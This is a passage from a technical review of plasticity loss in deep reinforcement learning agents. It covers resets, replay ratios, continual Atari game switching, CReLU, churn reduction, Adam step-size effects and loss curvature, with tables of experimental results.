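- **Unlucky starting weights.** Resetting DrQ's layers to exactly the random values they had at the start worked about as well as drawing new ones. The original weights were fine, and training had made them worse.
- **Optimiser state.** Clearing the optimiser's running statistics without changing the weights had almost no effect. With the usual settings, these statistics forget old gradients within about 1,000 updates anyway.
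- **Ordinary regularisation.** Weight penalties and dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, both lowered the IQM of SAC and DrQ.
- **Depth.** SPR did best when only its last layer was reset, and resetting the whole network did noticeable damage. Its earlier layers apparently held knowledge that was worth keeping.

### The replay ratio as a condition

Whether resets help depends heavily on the replay ratio. These are the IQM scores for SAC on the 10 control tasks, with ordinary one-step targets:

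| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Without resets, the extra updates steadily destroy the agent's performance. With resets, the agent does best at 32 updates per step and still learns at 256. At one update per step, resets seem to reduce performance, though the intervals overlap.

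AltNet's experiments on four control tasks, with 10 seeds, show a similar pattern. At a ratio of 1, plain resets lowered SAC's average return on cheetah-run from 614 to 527. At a ratio of 4, they raised it from 534 to 618 and also helped on the other three tasks. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) tested ratios of 1, 2 and 4 and found that higher ratios produced larger spikes in the network's parameters and required more frequent resets.

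The effect of resets also depends on how many steps of real reward the targets count before bootstrapping. Targets that count more steps are less biased but noisier. Resets had no effect on SPR with three-step targets but improved its performance by up to 40% with 20-step targets. Nikishin and colleagues had expected this, because noisier early targets make an agent more likely to overfit.

This evidence does not show that a high replay ratio is the root cause of plasticity loss. Klein and colleagues argue that it only amplifies the loss, because Double DQN loses plasticity on some games at the ordinary ratio. Comparing how often the agents reuse data strengthens their case. Double DQN trains on each transition only about eight times, so heavy reuse cannot be necessary for the loss. SAC with one update per step and batches of 256 trains on each transition 256 times on average, yet resets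 did not help it.

The SAC results are consistent with a stronger role for the replay ratio, since the problem appears in SAC's scores only when the ratio is high. But an agent at a ratio of 1 has few updates to relearn with after a reset, so the performance lost to resetting may hide a small benefit.

### The critic's early loss

If overtraining on early data is the problem, a high replay ratio should do most of its harm early in training. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* tested this with DrQ-v2, a later version of DrQ. It tracked scores and the fraction of active units, which is the share of a network's neurons with an output above zero.

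One study compared agents trained with and without data augmentation. Resets improved the agent considerably without augmentation, but with it they helped only slightly and sometimes hurt performance, so augmentation seems to prevent most of the plasticity loss that resets repair. Augmentation also restored the critic's fraction of active units almost to that of a new network, but made little difference to the encoder and the actor.

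The researchers then changed the augmentation setting partway through training. Turning it off after the critic had recovered did no harm, but turning it on late, after the critic had lost many active units, did not rescue the agent. They concluded that early loss of plasticity becomes irrecoverable unless something prevents it in time. This is a little too strong, because in another of their experiments, giving the critic fresh weights through plasticity injection after a million steps without augmentation raised the score substantially.

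The researchers argue that the first bootstrapped targets are far from the true values and change quickly because they come from few, low-quality transitions. Later, the critic gradually loses active units as it settles on its final values. They call this late loss benign because an agent that learns only one task has less need to keep adapting.

The best evidence for the importance of timing comes from a method that changes the replay ratio during training. The agent starts at 0.5 updates per step. Once the critic's fraction of active units has almost stopped changing between checks, the ratio rises to 2. In five runs on quadruped-run, the switch came after between 0.55 and 1.2 million steps. The average returns after 2 million steps were:

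| Replay ratio | Quadruped-run | Walker-run | Cheetah-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 throughout | 579 | 710 | 828 |
| 2 throughout | 417 | 709 | 793 |
| 0.5, then 2 | 784 | 758 | 880 |

On quadruped-run, a replay ratio of 2 hurt the agent when used from the start of training but helped when introduced later. A method that varied the ratio during training reached a median human-normalised score of 48.7% on 17 Atari 100k games, compared with 22.6% to 30.3% for fixed ratios.

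Other results suggest that losing plasticity late in training can sometimes be harmful. When AltNet's resets stopped after 400,000 steps on quadruped-run, performance declined, even though most of the improvement had already happened. However, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports that plasticity can partly recover as new data arrive.

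### A gradient that fades as the buffer grows

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* gives a different reason why old data could hold an agent back. Its theory describes a simplified agent that repeatedly plays one episode and then refits its network to all the data so far. When round k begins, the network has already minimised the error on the old data, so that data contributes no gradient. Apart from changes in the targets, which the paper sets aside, the gradient comes only from the new episode, which makes up 1/k of the buffer.

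If each new episode produced the same size of error, the signal from it would be 100 times weaker in round 1,000 than in round 10. The paper argues that a network with such small gradients can get stuck near saddle points, where the loss is almost flat even though lower values are nearby.

Applying this to real agents raises two more problems besides the missing target term and the assumption of an unlimited buffer. A small starting gradient may just mean that the network already predicts the new data well. The agents in the experiments also use Adam or a close variant, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so smaller gradients do not necessarily produce smaller steps.

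The remedy, sample weight decay, makes the agent train more often on recent transitions. A transition's weight depends on its age in steps:

$$w = \max\left(w_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{\text{age}}{T}\right)$$

The chance of sampling a transition is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With the settings for Double DQN and SAC, T = 80,000 and w_min = 0.1, a transition's weight falls to its minimum after 72,000 steps. In a full buffer of a million transitions, the newest 7.2% supply about 30% of the training samples. The 1/k decay remains, because the newest transition's share of the training still shrinks as the buffer grows and is never more than ten times what uniform sampling would give.

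Besides the three Atari games, the researchers tested the method on nine control tasks. On humanoid-run, where a simulated human body learns to run, it raised the average return from 190 to 229. They also tried 25 combinations of T and w_min with five seeds each, and every average was between 202 and 242. The gain was 17% to 30% at replay ratios of 1, 2 and 5, and largest at 5, as one would expect if a high ratio makes the agent depend too much on old data.

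The theory does not explain why similar weighting schedules gave such different results. When the weights followed a squared version of the same curve, the return fell to 133, well below the 190 of uniform sampling. The researchers attribute this to down-weighting old data too aggressively. But the straight-line schedule with T = 20,000 did well, even though it favours the newest data more sharply, assuming that the squared curve used the standard T.

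The method reduced gradient fading mainly in the middle and later stages of training, whereas in the work on image-based agents the serious damage occurred at the start. These may be different problems. Early damage comes from overfitting to a few transitions or from runaway value estimates, while gradients fade because the replay buffer is very large.

### Noise in the environment

Bordne and Biedenkapp used noise to test whether early data have too much influence. If an agent gives equal weight to all its experience, random errors with an average of zero should largely cancel out. If it gives too much weight to its first transitions, their errors could do lasting harm, and methods that preserve plasticity should help more as the noise increases.

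They trained SAC for a million steps on walker-run, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk, with replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8 and five seeds. They added random noise either to the agent's observations or to its actions. They also measured the critic's plasticity with a probe task like that of Lyle and colleagues, but built each target by adding a random offset to the network's own prediction for that input:

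$$y(x) = f_\theta(x) + \sin(\epsilon_x), \qquad P = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

Here ε is a random angle, and L is the error, measured before and after a fixed number of training steps. The starting error is about 0.5 however large the network's values have become, which makes checkpoints easier to compare. If training reduces the error to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

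Under observation noise, the advantage of resets over plain SAC grew with the noise level, as predicted. Under action noise, resets still helped, but their advantage did not grow. The scores are averages over three tasks with the best replay ratio for each method, so the results give moderate support at most.

The probe showed that the effect of noise on plasticity depended on the task. On quadruped-run, most runs that failed to beat random play had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more noise produced more such runs. On walker-run, the easiest task, noise left the critic more plastic. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept the agent from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

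Agents lost the most plasticity at the start of training. In agents with resets, plasticity dropped again after each reset, but less each time. This fits the idea that training on a small replay buffer causes the loss, because each new network starts with more data than the last.

In the hardest noisy setting, the instability that outweighed this loss appeared in the agent's value estimates. Under strong observation noise on quadruped-run, plain SAC's highest predicted values grew dramatically, and training did not recover. Layer normalisation mainly prevented this divergence, while still allowing some loss of plasticity. Resets alone gave the best results under observation noise, and adding layer normalisation to them lowered scores at every noise level. On humanoid-walk, the values did not diverge, and agents with only mild plasticity loss still often failed under strong noise, so neither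 problem fully explains the failures there.

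## One agent playing a repeating sequence of Atari games

In most of the experiments so far, the agent stayed on one task, so its data changed only because its behaviour and value estimates did. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also changed the task, training a single Rainbow agent on a fixed sequence of Atari games that repeated many times. They checked how well the agent learned each game each time that game came up again.

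### The switching protocol

The agent plays a game for 20 million frames, a tenth of a standard run, and then switches to the next one. It keeps its weights and replay buffer throughout. In a billion frames, an agent cycling through ten games visits each one five times, with 180 million frames of other games between visits. The longest experiments ran for two billion frames and took 50 days.

When a new game starts, the replay buffer is still full of transitions from the previous one, so the training data changes gradually. At the standard buffer size, new transitions replace all the old ones within 4 million frames, and the agent trains on the current game alone for the remaining 16 million.

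The main experiment used Alien, Atlantis, Boxing, Breakout and Centipede. Rainbow learned fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits to most of the games, it learned more slowly, ended with a lower score, and eventually stopped improving. A sequence of ten games gave a similar result. DQN declined in the same way, so the components that Rainbow adds to DQN are not the cause.

The researchers also varied the length of the visits. With 50 million frames per visit, performance had already dropped by the second visit. With 10 million, the decline was milder even though the agent switched games twice as often, so the number of switches can't be the only factor. Longer visits may do more damage because the network adapts more closely to one game before the next one starts.

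### A reset agent that nobody ran

A lower score on a return visit could mean that the agent has forgotten the game, but an agent that had forgotten everything and could still learn as well as ever would climb back to the level of its first visit. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared Rainbow with a "reset agent", which would get new weights, an empty buffer and a cleared optimiser at every switch. An agent that scores below this baseline has lost plasticity, because it learns worse than a fresh network does with the same number of frames.

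Instead of training the reset agent, they copied each game's learning curve from the first visit onto every later one. This is reasonable because a reset agent should reach the same level each time on average, but it leaves out the variation between resets. It is also unclear whether the first-visit curves come from the sequence itself. If they do, only the curve for Alien, the first game, started from random weights. Any plasticity lost before the first visit to the other games would lower their baselines, so the comparison would understate the loss.

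Each curve averages only five runs because the experiments took so long. The researchers call their results demonstrative, meaning that the results show these agents can fail in this way, not that they always will.

### What changed inside the network

To see why the agent stopped learning, Abbas and colleagues examined its network halfway through each visit to Alien. After the convolutional layers, Rainbow's network splits into two branches, each with a hidden layer of 512 units. One branch estimates how good the current state is, and the other estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than the alternatives. For comparison, they trained another agent on Alien alone for the same number of frames.

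The first measurement was how far each agent's weights had moved since the start of a visit to a game, as a percentage of the distance they moved on the first visit. On the tenth visit, the switching agent's weights moved 20% as far and the uninterrupted agent's 75% as far. The uninterrupted agent's training loss was falling, so it had less left to correct. The switching agent's weights changed little even though its loss had grown large.

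The gradients had shrunk too. The researchers measured them by counting the non-zero entries, by adding up their absolute values, and by taking the square root of the sum of squares. The first two measures collapsed, but the third fell less. This pattern can arise when a few large entries remain. For example, if a gradient goes from 100 entries of 0.1 to a single entry of 0.9, the count falls by 99% and the sum by 91%, but the root of the sum of squares falls by only 10%. The count is especially informative because Rainbow's optimiser, Adam, can scale up small gradients but not a gradient that stays at zero.

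Finally, fewer than 1% of the units in the two hidden layers were active, which is about five out of 512. An inactive ReLU blocks learning because of how the gradient is calculated. A unit with incoming weights w computes z = w·x + b and outputs h = max(0, z). The gradient for its incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot \mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot x$$

where the middle factor is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is negative, the gradient is zero, however large the error is. The outgoing weights get no gradient either, because theirs is proportional to h. The earlier layers receive their error signal through the same units, so with five active units they learn from only a small part of it. The convolutional layers kept many active units, but they depended on gradients from the layers that had collapsed.

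The researchers counted non-zero outputs, whereas the dormancy score averages each neuron's output over a batch. The 1% could therefore reflect units that are dead on every screen or units that each respond to a few screens. Because they took measurements at the same point in each visit, their data cannot establish whether the units went silent before the gradients shrank. To find out whether silent units were holding the agent back, they had to keep the units active and see if the agent recovered.

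### Keeping half the outputs active

They did this by replacing ReLU with CReLU, short for concatenated ReLU, which turns each input into two outputs:

$$\mathrm{CReLU}(z) = [\max(0, z),\ \max(0, -z)]$$

An input of 3 gives (3, 0) and an input of −2 gives (0, 2). Unless the input is exactly zero, one of the two outputs is positive and passes a gradient back, so half of the outputs are active whatever the agent has learned.

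With CReLU, Rainbow matched or exceeded its first-visit performance in all five games. On Alien, its weights kept changing even more than those of the uninterrupted agent. Adding CReLU did not change the exploration method, so weaker exploration on later visits probably does not explain the original decline.

Doubling the outputs doubles the number of weights in the next layer, and a larger network might do better for that reason alone. The researchers therefore also built a version with half as many units and roughly half the weights of the original network. It scored lower than the large version but did not lose plasticity. This rules out extra capacity as the explanation more convincingly than the plasticity injection experiments could, since injection always adds weights.

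When agents trained from scratch on single games for 100 million frames, CReLU and ReLU gave comparable scores. *PLASTIC* likewise found no gain from CReLU alone on Atari 100k, so CReLU is not a better activation function for Atari in general. Silent units seem to have limited Rainbow after repeated game switches but not during ordinary training on one game.

The experiment does not show why the units became inactive. A new game changes the screens, rules, useful actions and reward sizes all at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of changing inputs from those of changing targets.

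### How much change it takes

Some Atari games have several modes, which are variations on the same game. Abbas and colleagues repeated the experiment with modes instead of games, again with 20 million frames per visit.

| Game | Modes | Result over repeated visits |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 10 | Performance declines, most clearly in four modes |
| Freeway | 8 | The agent recovers faster and exceeds its earlier scores |
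| Space Invaders | 10 | Performance holds up in all modes but one |

Breakout's modes look much alike, but in the four with the worst plasticity loss, the player can also steer the ball or catch and release it. The researchers suggest that these changes in dynamics caused the loss. CReLU prevented the loss in all ten Breakout modes but made no significant difference in Space Invaders, where there was little loss.

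Loss of plasticity seems to depend partly on how similar the tasks are, but the researchers concede that this similarity is hard to characterise in advance. If they call two tasks dissimilar only after seeing the agent fail, the explanation becomes circular. Testing it would require more than three games and a measure of similarity chosen beforehand.

The same question applies to changes within a single game. In *Adaptive Rational Activations to Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Delfosse, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) used their own judgement to sort 15 games into three groups. In stationary games, the screens change little as the agent improves. In dynamic games, they change more, but early enough that even a weak agent sees the changes. In progressive games, the agent has to master one stage before it sees the next.

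If these changes caused loss of plasticity, the progressive games should benefit most from fresh weights. The table compares the three groups with Nikishin and colleagues' results for plasticity injection.

| Type of game | Consistent gain from injection | Minor gain | Negligible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Breakout, Space Invaders | Video Pinball | Kangaroo, Pong, Skiing, Tennis, Tutankham |
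| Dynamic | Enduro | Asterix | Battle Zone, Qbert |
| Progressive | none | James Bond, Seaquest, Time Pilot | none |

All three progressive games improved only slightly, and some of the minor gains may be noise. Two of the three games with consistent gains are stationary. Sorting the games this way may still help identify which are at risk, but it does not predict where the loss is worst.

Delfosse and colleagues' own evidence comes from DQN agents with learnable activation functions, each a ratio of two polynomials whose coefficients train along with the network's weights. These functions raised the average score from 9% to 308% of the human level in James Bond and from 15% to 341% in Time Pilot. But they also doubled the score in Breakout, which is stationary, so a higher score does not show that the agent had trouble adapting to change.

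A second experiment distinguishes the two better. The researchers took a trained agent's final activation functions, froze them, and trained new agents with them. In stationary games, the frozen functions sometimes did better than ones that kept adapting. In dynamic and progressive games, continued adaptation was important, which suggests that the demands on the network change in these games.

Delfosse and colleagues' ordinary DQN agents also lost performance during training on James Bond, Seaquest and Time Pilot. The agents used leaky ReLU, so dead units cannot have caused the drops. Double DQN, which reduces overestimation of action values, only delayed the drops. The researchers concluded that overestimation may contribute to the drops but cannot fully explain them.

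Klein and colleagues add that DQN and other agents with a replay buffer are typically more sensitive to such changes than agents such as PPO, which train only on recent experience.

### What CReLU leaves in place

The CReLU agent still forgot games and had to relearn each one when it returned, as the ReLU agent did. But it kept the ability to relearn them, which the ReLU agent lost.

Abbas and colleagues also trained an ordinary Rainbow agent on each game for 200 million frames without interruption, which shows how much forgetting hurts performance. In Atlantis and Boxing, the agent can do well within a single visit, so starting over does little harm. In the other three games, the CReLU agent fell further behind the uninterrupted agent on each visit. It gained a little on some return visits, but the uninterrupted agent could build on everything it had already learned.

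The researchers report that Rainbow retained nothing between visits to a game or mode in any of their experiments. Freeway seems to be an exception, since the agent recovered faster each time it returned to a mode. Either the agent kept some of its skill, or playing the other modes helped it relearn.

They also doubt that agents like Rainbow should be expected to remember a game from over 100 million frames ago. The replay buffer no longer holds transitions from that game, so nothing in the training data stops later updates from overwriting what the network learned.

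### Task sequences with a real reset agent

In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared a PPO agent trained through a whole sequence of tasks with one that got a completely new network at every switch, a comparison that Abbas and colleagues only approximated. The simplest sequences repeat one control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and add a different fixed random offset to the agent's observations each time. Others use successive levels of a game from ProcGen, a suite that generates its levels by algorithm, or a series of movements for one simulated body.

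The table gives average scores over the whole sequence, where higher is better. C-CHAIN is the researchers' remedy.

| Sequence | One network throughout | New network for each task | C-CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 10 offsets | 62 | 300 | 160 |
| MountainCar, 5 offsets | −347 | −323 | −246 |
| StarPilot, 5 levels | 8.0 | 13.1 | 19.7 |
| Heist, 5 levels | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Walker: stand, walk, run | 305 | 396 | 473 |
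| Quadruped: walk, run, walk | 250 | 235 | 315 |

In CartPole, the performance of the agent with one network collapsed after the first task, even though only the observations changed between tasks, not the physics or rewards. In MountainCar, the offsets were a hundredth of the size, and the gap between this agent and the one with new networks was much smaller. This is only a hint that larger changes do more harm, because the games also differ in other ways. In ProcGen, the agent with new networks had the higher average in all 16 games, although the difference was negligible in several, such as Heist and Leaper.

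C-CHAIN often beat an agent that started each task with new networks. Tang and colleagues conclude that in ProcGen the reset agent still loses plasticity within each task. But C-CHAIN keeps its weights, so its advantage could also come from reusing skills from earlier levels, and the result doesn't prove that the reset agent lost plasticity. Tang and colleagues use skill reuse to explain their results with simulated bodies, where learning to stand helps with learning to walk.

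### Churn

C-CHAIN works by reducing churn, the change that an update causes in a network's outputs for data outside the training batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, note that it occurs at every training step. If x is in the batch and x̄ is not, an ordinary gradient step with learning rate η changes the output for x̄ by about

$$C(\bar{x}) \approx -\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[N(\bar{x},x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\right], \qquad N(\bar{x},x) = \nabla_\theta f(\bar{x})^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

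Here f is the network's output, and N is the neural tangent kernel. Suppose N is 1.0 between a state and itself, and 0.9 between that state and another. An update that raises the first state's value by 0.20 then raises the second's by 0.18, even if the second value was already correct. If N between the two states were 0, the second value would not change.

Tang and colleagues argue that this gets worse over a sequence of tasks. To fit a task from limited data, the network learns to treat many inputs alike, so their gradients become similar and the kernel loses rank. The network starts the next task with these similar gradients, so each update disturbs more of its other outputs. Learning becomes less stable, which lowers the rank further.

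C-CHAIN penalizes changes in the network's outputs on a second batch of recent data. In StarPilot, the kernel's rank fell overall in the ordinary agent but stayed high with C-CHAIN. The researchers also split the penalty's gradient into parts parallel and perpendicular to the ordinary PPO gradient. The parallel part mostly changes the size of the ordinary update, while the perpendicular part mostly makes the gradients of different inputs less alike. Both parts helped in StarPilot and Chaser, and the perpendicular part helped more.

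This is good evidence that reducing churn helps these agents, but weaker evidence that churn causes plasticity loss in general. In a supervised test, the researchers trained a network on 50 tasks in sequence, each with random labels for handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 15% with ordinary training, 25% with C-CHAIN, and 86% with a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. Most of the plasticity loss in that test evidently had another cause, or at least a much better remedy. The researchers suggest that churn matters more in reinforcement learning because its effects build up over training.

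Churn also looks like a different failure from the one in Rainbow, whose gradients shrank almost to zero on Alien. In StarPilot, the ordinary PPO agent's gradients grew and became more alike. A network can apparently stop learning either because its updates are too small or because each update disturbs too many other outputs. ReDo, which recycles dormant neurons and should help mainly with the first problem, raised the total ProcGen score only from 55 to 61, while C-CHAIN reached 102.

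The switching Atari protocol used agents with replay buffers, so the closest match among these experiments is a sequence of three miniature Atari-like games: Space Invaders, Asterix and Seaquest. C-CHAIN raised Double DQN's average score on this sequence from 22.0 to 29.5, with 12 runs per method. The researchers did not train a reset agent on it, so the gain could come from more stable learning within each game as well as from preserved plasticity.

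Two papers from 2026 also start from the kernel. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* attributes the loss to churn and falling kernel rank, and proposes a new type of layer to counter it. *SPHERE* reports that the performance of mixture-of-experts networks, which divide the work among several subnetworks, declines over sequences of tasks.

### Testing whether more change means more loss

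Besides standard Atari, Plasticine includes task sequences. In some, ProcGen games switch to a new level every 2 million steps. In others, a simulated body learns a series of movements, such as a dog that learns to stand, walk, run and trot, with a million steps for each. Yuan and colleagues write that plasticity loss grows in proportion to how much the environment changes.

Their experiments do not test this. The Atari agent is a variant of DQN, while the task sequences use PPO, so a difference between the scenarios could come from the algorithm. The results are also evidence against strict proportionality, since Rainbow coped with most of the Space Invaders modes, while PPO's performance collapsed on CartPole when only its observations shifted. A direct test would use one algorithm and one game and vary only the size of the change, for instance by repeating the CartPole sequence with offsets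 of several sizes.

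## Testing the proposed causes on 128 small DQN agents

Inactive units, low feature rank and large weights all appear in agents that have stopped learning, but most of the studies so far tracked only one or two of these signs. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle and colleagues tested several together. They trained 128 small DQN agents, measured each one's plasticity with their sine-wave probe tasks, and checked whether any suspected cause could explain the differences.

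### Image classification as a game

The researchers turned image classification into a game with ten states and ten actions. In each state, the agent sees an image of the matching class, taken from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The game has three versions:

- **True labels.** The agent scores a point if its action matches the class of the image. The next image comes from a random class.
- **Random labels.** The rules are the same, but each image has a random class, so the agent has to memorise the images.
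- **Sparse reward.** Only action 9 in state 9 scores. A correct action leads to the next state and a wrong one to a random state, so the agent has to name a series of images correctly to reach state 9 reliably.

In the first two versions, the agent's actions don't affect which images it sees, so the inputs keep the same distribution throughout training. The targets still change because the agent bootstraps. With a discount of 0.99 and a network that starts by predicting zero, the target for a correct action starts at 1, rises to 1.99 after the target network refreshes, then to 2.97, and so on towards 100. The target for a wrong action is always one point lower.

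At the end of this climb, the correct action is worth 100 and the other nine are worth 99. A network that predicted 99.1 for every action would have a mean squared error of only 0.09, but its choice of action would be no better than chance. Lyle and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in their agents, so neither the score nor the training error is a good substitute for measuring plasticity directly.

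Every 5,000 training steps, they paused each agent and copied its network. They trained the copy for 2,000 steps on each of ten random functions, starting from the saved weights each time, and then resumed training the original on its game. The agents differed in task, images, optimiser and random seed. Some had a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, and others had a small convolutional network.

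### Correlations that change sign

For each agent, the researchers recorded the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the feature rank and the share of inactive units. They reasoned that if one of these caused plasticity loss, its correlation with plasticity should have the same sign in every setting, but the sign varied for all four.

| Measurement | What reverses the correlation |
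|---|---|
| Size of the weights | Switching between CIFAR-10 and MNIST images |
| Rank of the weight matrices | Switching between CIFAR-10 and MNIST images |
| Feature rank | Changing the reward rules |
| Share of inactive units | Changing the reward rules |

With CIFAR-10 images, for example, agents with larger weights had lost more plasticity, but with MNIST images they had lost slightly less. The correlations were weak, and in many settings there were none. Agents also often lost plasticity without having inactive units.

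These results rule out any theory in which one of the four measurements determines plasticity in every network. Lyle and colleagues also write that a factor with a reversed correlation can be "ruled out as a causal factor". This claim is too strong, because a harmful factor can have a reversed correlation if a second harmful factor varies with it.

Suppose that every 10 units of weight size add 0.10 to the loss of plasticity, and every 10% of inactive units adds 0.05. Agent A has a weight size of 10 and 40% inactive units, so its loss of plasticity is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Agent B has a weight size of 15 and 10% inactive units, so its loss is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Agent B has larger weights but has lost less plasticity, even though larger weights increase the loss in both agents.

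A cause may also matter only in extreme cases. In the Rainbow agent that switched between Atari games, fewer than 1% of the hidden units were active, and an activation function that kept half the outputs active restored learning. If inactive units do little harm until they make up most of a layer, a group of agents with few inactive units would show no clear correlation. The lack of a clear correlation could also be due to chance, since 128 agents spread evenly over three tasks and two sets of images would leave only about 21 in each group.

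A better test is to change a suspected cause directly, which later studies did for two of the four. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained networks on MNIST images with repeatedly shuffled labels and added the rank penalty that Kumar and colleagues had used on DQN. The feature rank stayed high, but the error still grew from task to task, so keeping the rank high was not enough to prevent loss of plasticity, at least in this setting.

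Direct testing gave more support to the rank of the weight matrices as a cause. In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) built networks whose initial weight matrices had only a few strong directions, and scaled all the matrices to the same overall size. The fewer strong directions there were, the more steps a network needed to fit a set of digits perfectly. They attribute this to the error signal shrinking when it passes back through a weak direction, which slows learning in the earlier layers if a new task depends on that direction.

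Uneven weight matrices can therefore slow learning, even though weight rank failed the correlation test. It is less clear how much they limit real agents. When Kastner and colleagues periodically evened out the weights of SAC agents, the agents scored lower than plain SAC at one update per step but compared better at higher replay ratios.

### Adam after a sudden change of targets

Lyle and colleagues also ran two smaller experiments to look for mechanisms. In the first, they trained a network on random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, repeatedly reshuffling the labels. With the Adam optimiser's default settings, training soon diverged. Most of the ReLU units died, and the network failed at a task that a newly initialised one could solve.

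The cause is the way Adam chooses its step size. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

$$\text{step} = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v+\bar\epsilon}+\epsilon}$$

Here α is the learning rate, and the two ε terms are small constants that prevent division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, but this correction fades after a few thousand steps. If the gradient is steady, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about α. With the defaults β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m adapts within about ten steps, while v takes about a thousand.

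Suppose a weight's gradient has settled at 0.01 because the network has almost memorised its labels, and a reshuffle raises it to 1. On the next step, m is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 and v is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011. The square root of v is 0.033, so the weight moves by 3.3α. The table shows later steps if the gradient stays at 1. The tuned settings are the ones Lyle and colleagues used to fix the problem.

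| Steps since the change | Default Adam, step ÷ α | Tuned Adam (β₂ = 0.9, ε̄ = 0.001), step ÷ α |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

With the tuned settings, the two averages cover the same period. An average can never be larger than the root mean square of the same values, so no step is longer than α. The larger constant also keeps steps short when the gradients are tiny. The tuned network avoided the collapse.

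The example follows a formula from Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, that gives Adam's step size after the gradient jumps by any factor. They also measured these jumps in PPO agents playing a survival game and found that the gradient grew by only about 29% on average after each new batch of experience. By the formula, that would lengthen Adam's steps by about a quarter. Hundredfold jumps may therefore be rare, although the average could include a few large ones, and DQN could behave differently.

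Ellis and colleagues' remedy restarts Adam's correction for starting its averages at zero each time the targets change, which shortens the next steps. On ten Atari games, it raised DQN's score from 28.8% to 65.7% of the human level. But if the gradient hasn't jumped, the first step after each restart is only about 0.3α, and the steps return to full length slowly. They compare this to a learning-rate warm-up, which could explain some of the gain even if no steps were oversized.

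Many DQN agents are already partly protected because they usually use a much larger ε than the default in supervised learning. Lyle and colleagues suggest that practitioners found this setting by trial and error because it made training stable.

### Gradient descent against random steps

Plasticity also declines when the optimiser is stable. Lyle and colleagues tested whether any movement away from a carefully chosen random initialisation has this effect, or whether training moves the weights in a particularly bad direction. They made two copies of a network. They trained one on the MNIST game with plain gradient descent, and at every update they moved the other's weights in a random direction by the same distance.

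They then compared the curvature of the loss landscape, measured by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. In a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is more than 2, the distance grows with every step, so the sharpest direction limits the learning rate for every direction.

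For example, if the sharpest direction has a curvature of 20, the learning rate can be almost 0.1. In a flatter direction with a curvature of 0.1, each step then covers about 1% of the remaining distance, and almost nothing remains after the probe's 2,000 steps. If the sharpest curvature rises to 2,000, the learning rate has to stay below 0.001. Each step in the flatter direction then covers at most 0.01% of the remaining distance, and about 82% of the original distance remains after 2,000 steps.

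Curvature rose in both networks, but the largest values grew much faster with gradient descent. The researchers also compared the gradients of different inputs by their cosine similarity:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

If this is negative, a step that reduces the error on input i increases it on input j. This interference developed in the trained network but not in the one that moved at random. Training had therefore made it harder for the network to learn than random movement alone would have.

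The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the steps' direction from the effect of the distance traveled. Random steps mostly cancel out, so 10,000 steps of length 0.001 end only about 0.1 from the starting point, while the same steps in a consistent direction cover a distance of 10. The trained network probably ended much farther from its initial weights, which could explain some of the sharpening.

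The learning curves on the probe tasks also point to curvature. Lyle and colleagues saw the curves become less steep and more erratic at later checkpoints in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images with true labels. Sometimes the error rose even on the batch that had produced the update, as happens when a step is too long for the local curvature. A network stuck in a poor local minimum would instead improve for a while and then level off at a high error. These networks were still improving slowly after 2,000 steps, so more steps might have closed some of the gap.

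### Wider networks and smoother outputs

Wider networks lost less plasticity in several combinations of architecture and images, but they still lost some, even when the convolutional network was too large for a single graphics processor. Lewandowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in supervised learning, where extra width or depth only delayed the loss. Their ResNet-18, a much larger image network, also lost plasticity on CIFAR-10 unless they regularised it.

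Lyle and colleagues then tried several remedies on four architectures. Layer normalisation and a different way of representing values worked best. The second method divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to predict a probability for each bin. With bins at whole numbers, a target of 2.3 becomes a probability of 0.7 for 2 and 0.3 for 3. This method preserved plasticity well but made the policy less stable in several cases.

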